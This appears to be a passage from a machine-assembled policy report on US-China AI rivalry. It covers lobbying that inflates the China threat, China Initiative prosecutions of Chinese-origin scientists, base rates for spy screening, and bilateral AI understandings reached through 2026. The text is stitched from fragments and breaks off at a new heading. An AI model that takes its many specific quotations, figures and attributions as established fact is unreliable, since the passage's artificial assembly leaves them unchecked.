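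The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* puts more weight on concentrated interests. A defence programme brings large sums to a few organisations and costs each taxpayer very little, so those organisations have good reason to study the subject and argue their case, while most voters do not. The organisations can exaggerate without lying, as someone would by warning beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches without mentioning how unlikely one is. Cato favours a smaller American military role abroad, so it has its own reasons to think that officials exaggerate threats.

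This theory predicts a more balanced debate when a policy's costs also fall heavily on somebody. Chip controls fit the prediction, because Nvidia loses billions of dollars to them and fights them. AI safety rules have the opposite problem to defence spending, because a few rich companies bear most of the cost while the benefits are spread across the whole public.

Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains how several such interests can combine. Armed forces and heavy industries each want something expensive, and they support one another's demands until the combined policy is more aggressive than any of them wanted. To win over a reluctant public, they spread what Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)* calls an ideology of persecution and encirclement. Snyder says leaders may come to believe it themselves. He thought democracies were less vulnerable because the voters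 who pay for such policies can remove the people responsible, but the Iraq debate gives reason to doubt that they do so quickly.

### The China argument in Washington

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and listed four Chinese advantages, each with a matching request.

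| Chinese advantage, according to Lehane | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|
| An authoritarian state can quickly gather data, energy, talent and money | Tax credits, loans, new power lines and faster permits |
| Beijing can push its AI on countries that need infrastructure money | More exports of American AI, and joint bans with allies on Chinese AI hardware |
| American state laws burden American companies more than Chinese ones | Protection from state rules on frontier models |
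| Chinese developers can ignore copyright | Legal protection for training on copyrighted work |

Other companies made similar arguments. According to Abiri, Google also asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and Anthropic asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". The argument had other uses before the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

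Warning that the US will lose the AI race to China does not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing that race. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. State governments had their own concentrated interest in keeping their powers, which may have helped balance the debate.

Companies that sell to the armed forces have an even more direct interest in a rival looking dangerous. In December 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Schimpf of the weapons maker Anduril gave a joint television interview, just after their companies had announced a partnership. Altman said the United States had to lead in AI because its adversaries would use it. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, who conceded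 that surveillance was dangerous but said Americans would have "far fewer rights if America's not in the lead". It also quotes Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a nine-gigawatt data centre in Utah despite local opposition. He told a CNN panel that China would take the lead if Americans stopped building data centres.

On 21 September 2026, President Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat. He then told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) replies that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too, because Chinese developers depend on distilling American models. It borrows Matt Sheehan's analogy of the United States as a speedboat and China as a water-skier behind it. The analogy holds only if Chinese developers do depend on distillation, and the evidence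 for that is disputed. If they can make progress without American models, they would catch up while American companies slowed down.

### Does regulation lose the race?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win in AI. If each country drops its rules for fear of the other, both end up less safe. He argues that giving up the rules makes sense only if a country can keep the lead it gains, if the rules slow developers down considerably, and if arriving first adds more security than loosely regulated AI takes away.

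Abiri cites Chatbot Arena scores to show that leads do not last. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had more computing power and more private AI investment ($109 billion in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion). Percentage gaps like this are a poor measure, and the lag in months has been steadier. Abiri's evidence suggests that the United States could not race for a year and then rely on its lead. But American companies have stayed ahead since 2023 by continuing to race, so he has not shown that speed is useless.

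His evidence that rules need not slow companies comes mostly from outside AI. When Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, it authorised those firms 40% faster than usual. The median time for an American drug review fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in recent years. Both examples compare one form of regulation with another, so they are good evidence that efficient rules are better than clumsy ones, but not that rules place no burden on companies. He accepts that rules can be expensive, and cites more than $50 billion a year in added costs for American banks after the financial crisis.

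Abiri has a better case against the claim that China leaves its developers alone. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks wrote that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. "Obviously not," he added. But China has had binding rules, including security assessments, for public generative AI services since August 2023, and Baidu's Ernie Bot waited about six months for approval.

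Abiri also gives examples of lighter regulation. Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules, and most leading Chinese models passed the official checks within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Sacks was wrong if he meant that China did not regulate AI, but his claim is more defensible if he meant that it had not copied Biden's order, since Chinese regulators concentrate heavily on political content.

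On security, Abiri argues that weaker rules would help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons, and would eventually make it more likely that somebody builds an AI that nobody can control. Rivals would have the same dangerous abilities within months. How far these risks outweigh the value of being first depends on whether a lead of a few months could decide the rivalry, the same unknown Emery-Xu and colleagues identified in their model.

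### Nvidia, Beijing and the industry's critics

Some groups gain when the threat looks smaller, or when it looks like a particular kind of threat. In May 2025 Nvidia said that new limits on its exports to China would cut $8 billion from that quarter's sales. Nvidia benefits if Chinese AI looks so strong that chip controls seem useless, as long as China doesn't seem hostile enough for chip sales to look dangerous. Jensen Huang's "right behind us" remark makes China look more capable in a way that supports fewer restrictions.

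Chinese officials and companies can gain both from stories of Chinese success and from stories of foreign pressure. OpenAI's warning to the White House provided material for both. Three days later, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that the company had acknowledged a shrinking American lead and wanted Washington to act against DeepSeek.

A Chinese chipmaker seeking subsidies would also benefit from citing both progress, as evidence that earlier money worked, and American hostility, as evidence that more is needed. Snyder's theory would predict such claims from China's state industries and armed forces, and less correction of them in a one-party state. But outsiders know little about how ministries in Beijing compete for money. As Abiri notes, they have to infer motives from public statements and rule changes.

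Critics of the AI industry gain from calling the threat invented. Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, calls it "nothing more than a performative manipulation" on a page that also asks readers to help raise $125,000 by the end of October. The article cites polls showing that AI is unpopular, including one in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, and complains that Trump and Xi said little of substance about AI at their September summit. The polls help explain why companies would want a patriotic argument for building data centres, but they are not evidence of how good Chinese models are or how the Chinese armed forces plan to use them.

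### Telling inflation from self-interest

A motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. Amodei's estimate of China's lag in January 2025 was about right, although his company stood to gain from tighter chip controls. Abiri's position at a Chinese university is likewise not a good reason to dismiss his argument. The armed services all had a stake in their rival forecasts during the missile gap, but some forecasts were much more accurate than others.

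A claim that contradicts the speaker's own data is better evidence of inflation, and so is an estimate that changes when the speaker wants a different policy. In Lehane's letter, the claim about the American lead is consistent with his assessment of R1. He wrote that R1 was "at best on par with several US models" and that the lead was "not wide and is narrowing". If a Chinese model equals several American ones, the lead is small. Independent tests of R1 support both statements.

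Lehane's claim about copyright is weaker. He wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". Yet earlier in the same letter he said that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under that rule, halving a developer's resources undoes only the gain from the last doubling. OpenAI could reply that books and journalism are unusually valuable data, or that lawsuits might bankrupt a developer. But Lehane presented a worst case as a certainty and gave no evidence that copyright alone would decide the race.

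He also called DeepSeek "state-controlled", pointing out that Chinese law could force the company to hand over data or alter its models. That power is a real security concern, but it does not show that the government runs the company.

The second test compares the March letter with one from October 2025, in which OpenAI (2025) told the same White House office that a shortage of electricity threatened America's advantage. OpenAI wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. The comparison somewhat overstates China's lead, because most of its new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated output. Lehane had already listed energy among China's advantages in March and asked for new power lines. OpenAI had changed its emphasis to suit its request, as lobbyists do, but had not changed its account of China's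 goal.

Trump's position is less consistent. If whoever wins AI wins everything, it is hard to see why he let Nvidia sell China the H200 in December 2025, nine months before his post. His administration justified those sales by citing the need for American technological leadership, which is also the usual argument for restricting chips. Lutnick's aim of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips makes much more sense in a long contest for customers than in a race that one country is about to win for good. Trump also has not defined winning clearly enough for any measurement of Chinese AI to prove him wrong.

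## Suspicion of Chinese-origin AI researchers since the China Initiative

American fear of Chinese AI extends to people who work in American laboratories. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* cites a 2022 count by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States had first degrees from China and 37% had first degrees from the United States. A single spy among the Chinese-educated researchers could give Beijing the results of years of work, but a government that suspects all of them may drive away people who help keep the United States ahead.

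### What the China Initiative prosecuted

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018, under President Trump, to combat economic espionage and other illegal transfers of technology. A department fact sheet lists ten goals, including to give priority to cases of trade secret theft and to deal with "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry whom China had drawn into passing on technology.

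The Department of Justice (2021) stated on its web page for the programme that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. This is a good reason to pay special attention to Beijing, but it doesn't show what share of Chinese-born researchers are spies. That share could be tiny even if every spy in the country worked for China.

The department never clearly defined which cases belonged to the programme, so reporters at MIT Technology Review built their own database from court records and published it in December 2021. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. The reporters classed another 23 as research integrity cases, most of which accused a scientist of not telling an American funder about Chinese jobs or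 money. Most of the others concerned hacking, smuggling or breaches of export law. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

Courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants by then. That figure understates the prosecutors' success, because some cases were still open and many of the accused hackers lived in China, beyond the reach of American courts. Some of the espionage was serious. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal trade secrets.

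The disclosure cases had a worse record. Two days after the reporters asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from its public list. The revised list of 19 November 2021 still included Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but not Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, whom a judge had acquitted two months earlier.

### Two professors

The FBI arrested Chen, a mechanical engineer, on 14 January 2021. The Tech's *Grant fraud case against mechanical engineering professor Gang Chen dismissed* (2022) lists the charges as wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement in a tax return. Prosecutors said he had hidden Chinese appointments and contracts from the Department of Energy, which funded his research. They did not accuse him of giving China any secrets. They dropped the case a year later. Rollins explained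 in *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal* that her office had new information about whether the alleged omissions were material, meaning that they could have influenced the decision to fund him, and could no longer prove its case.

Hu, a nanotechnologist, was the first of the accused academics to stand trial. Prosecutors said he had defrauded NASA by hiding his work for a Chinese university while he held NASA grants. According to WPLN, a Nashville radio station, the FBI investigated Hu mainly through a Google search, yet its agents told a university administrator that they suspected he was a spy. The jury failed to agree on a verdict in June 2021.

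Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu that September, finding the evidence of bad intent unconvincing (Thomas, 2021, *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*). *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (Times Higher Education, 2021) adds that the judge thought Hu had been caught in a confusing set of rules. According to Fox News, the university later restored Hu to his tenured post and gave him $300,000 to restart his research.

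These are two of the best-known failures, but other disclosure cases succeeded. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, of lying about his role in the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese program to recruit scientists working abroad. But the prosecution led Lieber, one of America's leading chemists, to take a post in Shenzhen, China, in 2025.

### Why the programme ended

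Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) still called the Chinese government's espionage a growing danger and said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Scientists had also told him that the grant cases were creating a chilling atmosphere. He moved the work into a broader strategy covering several hostile states and told his division to check the evidence of intent, materiality and harm to security before prosecuting academics.

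The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, thought ending the China Initiative was a mistake that had emboldened China to keep spying. That would fit the deterrence model, but it is hard to test. The number of known spies depends on how hard the FBI looks for them, so a rise or fall after 2022 would have more than one explanation. Prosecutions also continued after Olsen dropped the Initiative's name, and the biggest AI espionage case so far began two years after his speech.

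### Fear among scientists

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, because a mistake on a grant form could now lead to a criminal charge.

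The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, helped run the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer it. The respondents also worried about anti-Asian violence, which had risen during the pandemic, so the China Initiative was not the only cause of their fear. Even so, the sample is too large to easily dismiss the problem as a few people's complaints.

A second study, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), measured what scientists did. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 its investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90% of the known cases concerned China. The study compared two groups of life scientists in the United States: 35,140 who had published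 with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. It then measured how the difference between the groups changed after 2018. This method removes any constant difference between the groups, as well as anything that affected both equally.

Compared with the second group, the scientists with Chinese ties published 2.1% fewer papers in the main medical database, and citations of their papers there fell by 10.1%. The 214 known targets were equal to less than 1% of the affected group, too few to cause such a fall in citations by themselves, so scientists whom nobody had accused must have changed what they did. Some of the 12 scientists the researchers interviewed were less willing to start projects with colleagues in China, and some had lost access to Chinese students and collaborators.

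The pandemic makes the result harder to interpret, because China's borders stayed closed for longer than most. The decline began in 2019, but that is only one year of evidence from before Covid. Part of the fall in citations may also reflect a loss of Chinese readers rather than worse research. And the study covers life scientists, who depend on NIH grants, so its findings may not apply to AI researchers, who can avoid federal paperwork by working for a company like Google.

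The damage probably extended to China. Jia and colleagues found that the fields most affected by the investigations grew more slowly than other fields in both the United States and China, though this is only a correlation.

### Who left and who never came

Chinese AI researchers in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of these, 100 were from China and worked at American institutions at the time. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. In earlier years, about 90% of Chinese people who earned American doctorates stayed long term. In a group of only 100, 87% is too close to that rate to show any change.

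Fear was therefore much more common than departure. This is partly because the two studies describe different people at different times. The survey covered all of science, just before the China Initiative ended. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than selling a house and moving a family. American AI companies pay extremely well, and 41 of the 87 who stayed were working for companies by 2025.

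A head count can understate the loss, though, because most of the ten who went to China took influential positions. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3. Across all fields, Xie and colleagues counted 2,621 scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States in 2021, up from about 900 in 2010, and the rise steepened after 2018.

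The larger change is among Chinese researchers who never came to the United States. In 2019, 59% of the top researchers at NeurIPS worked at American institutions, and 27% of those had come from China, so Chinese-origin researchers in America made up about 16% of the whole sample. By 2022 the shares were 42% and 38%, which again gives about 16%. But the proportion of all top NeurIPS researchers who came from China had risen from 29% to nearly half. The United States had kept its standing with Chinese researchers who were already there, but the proportion of China's top researchers working in America had fallen from 56% to about a third.

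Suspicion can explain only some of this. Pandemic travel bans stopped many students from coming, and Chinese universities and companies had become much better places to do AI research. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers could be traced had never studied or worked outside China, so an American policy of welcoming every applicant would still have missed many of them.

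### Spies, proven and alleged

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, Ding copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. He pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection for more than a year. While still employed by Google, he became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He also applied to a Chinese government talent programme, promising to help China build computing infrastructure that matched the rest of the world's.

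Ding's case is much stronger than Chen's or Hu's because prosecutors could show the jury what he took. His case also shows why AI companies worry about insiders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in March 2025 that the most valuable secrets may be only a few lines of code, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. He assumed some thefts had already succeeded.

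It is less clear how much of the danger comes from employees. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes insiders as the most damaging channel. But the think tank CSIS found that 46% of the publicly reported Chinese espionage incidents since 2000 that it had collected involved cyber espionage, which doesn't require a spy to work at the target. In about 10% of the cases where CSIS could identify the culprit, that person was not Chinese, and was usually an American whom Chinese officials had recruited. A company that watched only its Chinese staff would miss both cyber espionage and spies who are not Chinese.

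Other recent claims have much less evidence behind them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought both companies were building dangerous AI irresponsibly. In October he told a podcast that China already had spies at both. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he put his confidence at 90%, but he offered no evidence. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he named no suspects, rejected stereotypes about Chinese people and said he did not want a witch hunt. But he expected a ban on Chinese citizens at the laboratories, which he called a little sad because they were his friends. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible.

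Coxon may well be right that the companies have been infiltrated, since they are obvious targets. But even 90% confidence that a company has been infiltrated justifies very little suspicion of any one employee. If one employee in a thousand were a spy, a company with 2,300 employees would have about a 90% chance of employing at least one. Antena 3 made the claim sound more alarming by reporting that almost 40% of employees at American AI laboratories are Chinese. That figure is based on MacroPolo's 38%, which covers conference authors, many of them at universities, classified by where they took their first degree.

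The most famous allegation of 2026 concerned a customer rather than a researcher. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large buyer of Nvidia chips, was passing information to Beijing. She had a personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), who resigned on 12 November. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) notes that he resigned just after a report of a second relationship, with an executive who reported to him, so his resignation does not confirm the espionage claim.

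Nearly everyone involved has denied wrongdoing. Review Nepal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid U.S. Scrutiny Over Chip Export Controls* reports that Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and that Nvidia's board had found no sign of compromised company secrets. Singapore's authorities did not find enough evidence to prosecute Alice Huang for espionage, though they barred her from returning and warned her over inaccurate company filings. Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* points out that the relationship does not show that Jensen Huang disclosed anything confidential. China's Foreign Ministry called the spying allegation a smear. American intelligence agencies may have evidence they cannot publish, but outsiders cannot judge it.

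### Searching for ten spies among ten thousand

Finding spies is difficult even with a good test, because there are so few of them. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and its screening method catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. The method will catch nine spies but also flag about 500 innocent employees, so more than 98% of the people it flags will be innocent.

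The table shows how the result changes with other illustrative numbers. The method catches 90% of spies in every row.

| Spies among 10,000 employees | Innocent employees wrongly flagged | People flagged | Spies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 509 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 59 | 9 |
| 100 | 5% | 585 | 90 |

About 85% of the suspects would still be innocent if the test falsely flagged a tenth as many people, or if the company had ten times as many spies.

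Screening only Chinese-born employees helps less than one might expect. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 employees were born in China and that all ten spies are among them. The original method would flag about 159 people, 150 of them innocent. This is the best case for the policy, because it assumes that Beijing recruits only Chinese-born employees.

Companies can still look for spies, and a weak test can be useful as a first step if the next step is cheap and discreet. If companies ran a second, independent check of the same quality on the 509 suspects, about 33 would remain, of whom eight would be spies. The harm comes from treating the first flag as proof, as FBI agents did when they told Hu's university that he might be a spy.

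Nobody knows how many spies operate in the United States. A Cato Institute study counted 1,485 people who spied there between 1990 and 2019, for any country or company. That is about 50 a year in the whole population, but it excludes every spy who was never caught. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that the FBI had more than 2,000 investigations tied to the Chinese government, and that only a handful of cases led to prosecutions. The other suspects were not necessarily innocent, because counterintelligence officers often prefer watching a spy or disrupting an operation to going to court.

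*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study of Economic Espionage Act cases, found that Asian defendants were less likely than others to be convicted of espionage, which may mean that prosecutors charge innocent Asian people more often. The study could not rule out that Chinese Americans had also begun to commit more espionage. Kim's later white paper for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), estimated that up to one in three Asian Americans accused under the act may have been falsely accused. The true share could be lower, because a failed prosecution does not prove innocence.

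### Visas, revivals and passports

American policy towards Chinese researchers has been erratic since the China Initiative ended. A rule from May 2020 still keeps out graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Two weeks later Trump said Chinese students could keep coming as part of a trade deal, and by August he was talking about admitting 600,000. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners of any nationality. A student choosing where to spend five years on a doctorate has to plan around this uncertainty. It is also hard to believe that the administration considered Chinese students a grave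 danger if it was willing to bargain over their visas.

Republicans have tried to bring the China Initiative back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237–180 for a similar programme aimed at the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not take up the bill. House Republicans tried again in 2025 by putting an instruction in a spending bill, but Congress left it out of the final version in January 2026. Another attempt looks unlikely to succeed soon, because Democrats won the House in November 2026.

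Beijing also treats AI researchers as people who might give away secrets. According to the 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report on Beijing's advice to avoid the United States, anyone who went anyway had to report their plans in advance and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. Officials also feared that the United States might arrest Chinese executives and use them as bargaining chips, and they had the case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, in mind. Canada detained her in December 2018 at the request of the United States, and Trump said he might intervene in her case if it would help him get a trade deal. The technology site The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports to the company's parent. It is unclear whether the government ordered this or the company was protecting itself from rivals.

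### How well the spiral model fits

The travel limits are in some ways a small spiral, because each government is protecting its own secrets but can see the other's precautions as hostile. In Global Times' *Nvidia founder Jensen Huang’s abrupt resignation amid politically charged ‘Chinese spy’ allegations*, for example, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman accuses Washington of inventing spy stories as a pretext for restricting technology. As fewer researchers travel, each country also loses some of its best informal sources on how good the other's AI is and what the developers there want, so false estimates may last longer.

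Suspicion could also strengthen the rival it is meant to weaken, as it did in the 1950s. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The government held him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its first missiles. An AI researcher of the same stature might do as much for China today. But a single departure matters this much only when the person is exceptional, and the Carnegie figures show no exodus.

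The rest of the evidence fits the spiral model less well. Chinese recruitment was not a response to American suspicion. ITIF describes a 1950 letter in which a Chinese scientific association asked its members in America to come home, and the Thousand Talents Program began ten years before the China Initiative. Xu's and Ding's convictions prove that American fear of Chinese espionage is not a misperception. But the spying, like heavy investment in AI, is only weak evidence about China's wider aims, since a state that only wanted to keep up would also have good reason to steal AI secrets.

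The clearest misperception is that a Chinese-born engineer is probably a spy. Officials who know that Beijing spies on a large scale can slip into assuming this, although on any plausible estimate most such engineers are innocent. The United States can correct that mistake without trusting Beijing. It could limit access to model files and training methods to employees who need it, whatever their nationality, and investigate unusual copying, which is how Google eventually caught Ding. These measures would also stop some thefts by hackers and by Americans recruited by China, and would give talented students in Beijing one less reason to stay at home.

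## Attempts to correct the estimates

A government may misjudge how capable a rival's AI is, what the rival intends to use it for, or what caused a particular incident. Correcting the estimate requires information about that specific mistake, so a measure that helps with one kind may be useless for the others. A company that secures its model files against a rival country, for example, does not necessarily learn anything about that country.

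| Measure | Task it suits | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of released models | Estimating capability | Working, mainly for the American side |
| Exchange of testing methods | Estimating capability | Expected, with no published details |
| Unofficial talks between experts | Judging intentions | Running since 2019, with effects that are hard to measure |
| 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | Judging intentions | Both governments endorsed it |
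| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Judging intentions | The two governments describe it differently |
| Channel for AI incidents | Explaining incidents | Agreed, with no published rules |

### Measuring capability without permission

The biggest improvement in the estimates so far has come from testing and owes little to diplomacy. Guesses of how far China lagged behind the United States had ranged from zero to three years, and tests by CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI replaced them with an estimate of about half a year. The testers used models that Chinese companies had already released, so they did not need Beijing's cooperation, just as American satellites did not need Soviet permission to photograph launch sites.

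Chinese testers have less access to American models than American testers have to Chinese ones. The leading American models are closed, so a laboratory in Beijing cannot download and study them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. Both governments also know little about what the other country's developers have not released.

Official talks may help a little. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would make it harder for either side to dismiss the other's scores. But Bessent spoke only of exchanging methods, and Washington could adopt every Chinese test without learning how an unreleased Chinese model performs.

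### Talking about intentions

Experts convened by the Brookings Institution and by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have discussed AI and national security since 2019. Two leading participants, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and retired American general John Allen, wrote in 2020 that the group had considered which targets AI-enabled weapons should never strike. People without official posts can admit a fear or try out a compromise without committing their governments. They can also ask the other side what worries it instead of guessing, as Abbe recommends.

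It is much harder to show that these talks have corrected anyone's estimate, because they take place in private and nobody has published a comparison of officials' beliefs before and after. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, predicts that the most productive talks on AI and military security will remain non-governmental. That may be true only because the official talks have produced so little.

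American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, so each side heard objections it already knew. They held no second round before Biden left office. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the two governments agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to start a formal dialogue.

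Some people in China took this as a sign of weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Chinese respondents in the 2016 survey experiment had reacted similarly to an American concession. Tsinghua CISS also criticized Beijing for letting the United States propose many of the topics and for not setting out a clear public agenda in its preparations, which would have been an easy way to tell Americans what it wanted.

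### What the leaders agreed, in two versions

Since November 2024, American and Chinese presidents have reached four understandings on AI. In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed only to resume official talks. The table compares the two governments' accounts of the other three understandings. The points that appear in both accounts are the safest guide to what each government accepted.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
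|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Biden and Xi | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| September 2026, Trump and Xi in Washington | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
| November 2026, Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

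The 2024 statement is the clearest of the three, but it reveals little about either side's aims, because a government planning to attack its rival would also want to keep its nuclear weapons under human control. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) nonetheless considers it an achievement, because Beijing is usually sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. By agreeing, China accepted a small difference with Russia, a close partner.

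In September 2026 the two governments agreed on the substance but used different terms for the technology. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), states that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) omits this and uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as the White House applies its term to all advanced AI, but it could cause trouble if someone later argued that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" and did not need reporting.

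The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

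Xi may have agreed to more than Beijing published, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a military commitment. Even Bessent's version is unclear, since "any military decisions" would cover every drone strike and "major military actions" would not. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each attack. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by late November how the understanding would work. Meanwhile, both were investing in autonomous weapons. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

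Trump's account of what China wants changed between the two meetings. In September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). On the same day Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Xi's public position had hardly moved, so Trump may have understood it better by then. Or he may have changed his own mind and again assumed that Xi agreed. His speech at the summit, in which he rejected "globalist" regulation of AI, makes it hard to tell which.

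The next test is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investor report, lists AI regulation among the expected topics. It also reports that on 30 November Beijing announced an export licence requirement, starting on 29 December, for certain walking robots, their parts and their software, and that restrictions on some AI products may follow. The announcement came two weeks after Washington's limits on rented chips, which would fit a spiral, but the report does not connect the two.

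### When an agent breaks into a foreign network

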